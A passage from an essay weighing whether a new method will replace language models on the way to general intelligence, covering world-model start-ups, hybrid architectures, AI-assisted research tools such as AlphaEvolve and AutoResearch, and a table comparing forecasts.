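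He thinks language models became useful quickly because they copied what people had written, but that this also limits them to roughly what people know. A system that learned more as a brain does would have to learn from nothing, and would look unimpressive for most of that time. But once it could reach human level on its own, he sees nothing to stop it there. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed a lot of training to play as well as a skilled person, but little more to play much better.

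The main objection is that valuable technologies rarely improve this suddenly. Many people are looking for improvements, and they usually put an early, poor version to use long before it is good. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare but gives exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also says that anyone who predicts gradual progress has to name something that would hold the new method back, and he can't think of anything. But developers of new methods often run into obstacles they hadn't thought of, so his failure to name one is weak evidence that none exists.

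Byrnes and Alexander disagree about how useful current trends are for predicting when general intelligence will arrive. Alexander's view implies that we can extrapolate today's progress even through a change of method, because the new method will take over roughly where the old one stops. If Byrnes is right, language models' test scores have almost no bearing on the arrival date, and a plateau in them wouldn't be reassuring.

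### Who is paying for alternatives

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun left Meta to develop world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and that he still called language models a dead end in July 2026. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion before it had a product, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The investors include Nvidia, whose chips made the current approach possible. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the work begins with fundamental research and won't produce revenue as quickly as an ordinary start-up. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has also raised $1 billion for world models.

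Results so far are limited. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 support the aim of his approach, but that the current models remain brittle. In September, AMI's head of world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. World Labs had demonstrated its Marble system, including explorable game worlds, but had no clear main product.

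Other researchers are making similar moves. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which has also raised over $1 billion, is pursuing trial-and-error learning. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion with about 20 employees and no revenue, according to Dubach. These sums are large for untested ideas but small compared with what the leading laboratories spend. The Stanford Daily cites a 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI expected to burn through about $115 billion by 2029, more than a hundred times what AMI raised.

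Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, have had a clearer success. In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests extra points and lines for a geometry problem and a rule-based program works out what follows. It solved 25 of 30 problems from international mathematics olympiads, while the best earlier program had solved 10. But the advantage of adding a symbolic part lasted about 18 months. In July 2025 general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the whole olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

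Alternatives may also enter the mainstream one piece at a time. In a transformer, every token can exchange information with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for this step, called attention. State space models avoid this by carrying a summary of fixed size from token to token. Dubach describes Jamba, an AI21 model that uses one attention layer for every seven state space layers and handles long texts about three times as fast as a comparable model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a similar mixture. Dubach also cites a survey in which the top ten models on every major test were all transformers, so the mixtures hadn't taken the lead.

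These hybrids weaken the comparison with the bird and the helicopter. If engineers can replace some of a transformer's layers and still have a useful model, small improvements may lead from the transformer to a quite different architecture.

### What Sam Altman said

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bet that researchers would find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". He was speaking on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford.

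In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took Altman's remark as an admission that scaling won't lead to general intelligence. He contrasted it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build general intelligence. But in the same talk, according to The Stanford Daily, Altman told second-year students that they would graduate, in about 2028, into a world with general intelligence. He was answering a question about undervalued areas of research, and he added that models were now smart enough to help find the new architecture. So he was predicting that something better exists, which doesn't imply that current methods will fall short without it.

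OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more direct. He told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models can go was settled and that they would reach general intelligence. Both men were raising money for a company built on transformers, so their confidence isn't independent evidence. Altman's bet on a new architecture is a little more informative, because it doesn't obviously help him promote transformers.

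### Can AI systems find the next method?

Alexander and Altman both expect AI to speed up the search, and it has begun to help. Dubach describes AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the model builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a famous method from 1969 needs 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

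AlphaEvolve also made one part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened training by only 1%, because that part accounted for about a twentieth of the total time. So a large improvement to one component can do very little for the whole system.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a 630-line program that lets an AI agent edit the code for training a small model. The agent runs the new code for five minutes, checks the result and tries again. Karpathy tried it on code he had already tuned carefully. It found about 20 improvements, which also worked on larger models and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 carried out more of the research process and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop.

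These are real contributions, but all are far smaller advances than the transformer. The models METR tested also made only small gains on NanoGPT training. The systems are also local searches. A program that keeps whatever works best after five minutes would reject the rival method in the table above, which performs better only with far more computation. Automatic search could therefore speed up progress on current methods without helping the field find a better approach.

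AI might help with that less directly. Language models can propose large changes as well as small ones, and they know the literature of many fields, so they could suggest combinations like the one that produced the transformer. If they also make experiments cheaper, laboratories could pursue more unpromising ideas for longer. Somebody still has to decide which ideas deserve a large training run, a decision that a computer can't check in five minutes.

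Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new method, and groups them with other useful research tools, such as programming software. The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is awkward for him, since he had used that problem as an example of how fame and a million-dollar prize can fail to produce a discovery. But mathematicians know exactly what a proof must establish, while nobody has an equally precise description of the missing learning algorithm, if there is one.

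### Forecasts and what they assume

Many forecasts of general intelligence depend on an often unstated assumption about new methods. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, language models do most of the work of finding those methods. In early 2027, thousands of copies of a model at a fictional company discover a better form of memory and a more efficient way to learn from their own best work. Superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The forecasters have since revised their dates more than once, but the mechanism matters more than the dates. They assume only that today's method is good enough to help build its successor, not that it can reach general intelligence itself.

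The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects general intelligence much later. Its median date of 2050 assumes arrival before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so 2050 isn't the panel's overall median. The question allowed any method, and we can't tell from the date alone whether an expert expected a long wait for a new idea, slow adoption, or high costs.

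| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen first | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Language models find better methods | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 |
| Astral Codex Ten | May 2026 | Researchers find one idea as big as the transformer or deep learning | 25% chance of the idea by 2029–2031, median 2035–2042 |
| *A Bear Case* | Early 2025 | Researchers find a different approach | About 2030–2040 |
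| *Foom & Doom 1* | June 2025 | Researchers find a more brain-like method | About 2030–2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | April–May 2026 | Not specified | 2050, if before 2100 |

Alexander's dates are for finding an idea, which might not be enough, while the Institute's date is for a product on sale that meets its very strict definition of general intelligence. A laboratory could find the missing method in 2035, Alexander's median, and still need years to make it cheap and reliable enough for such a product.
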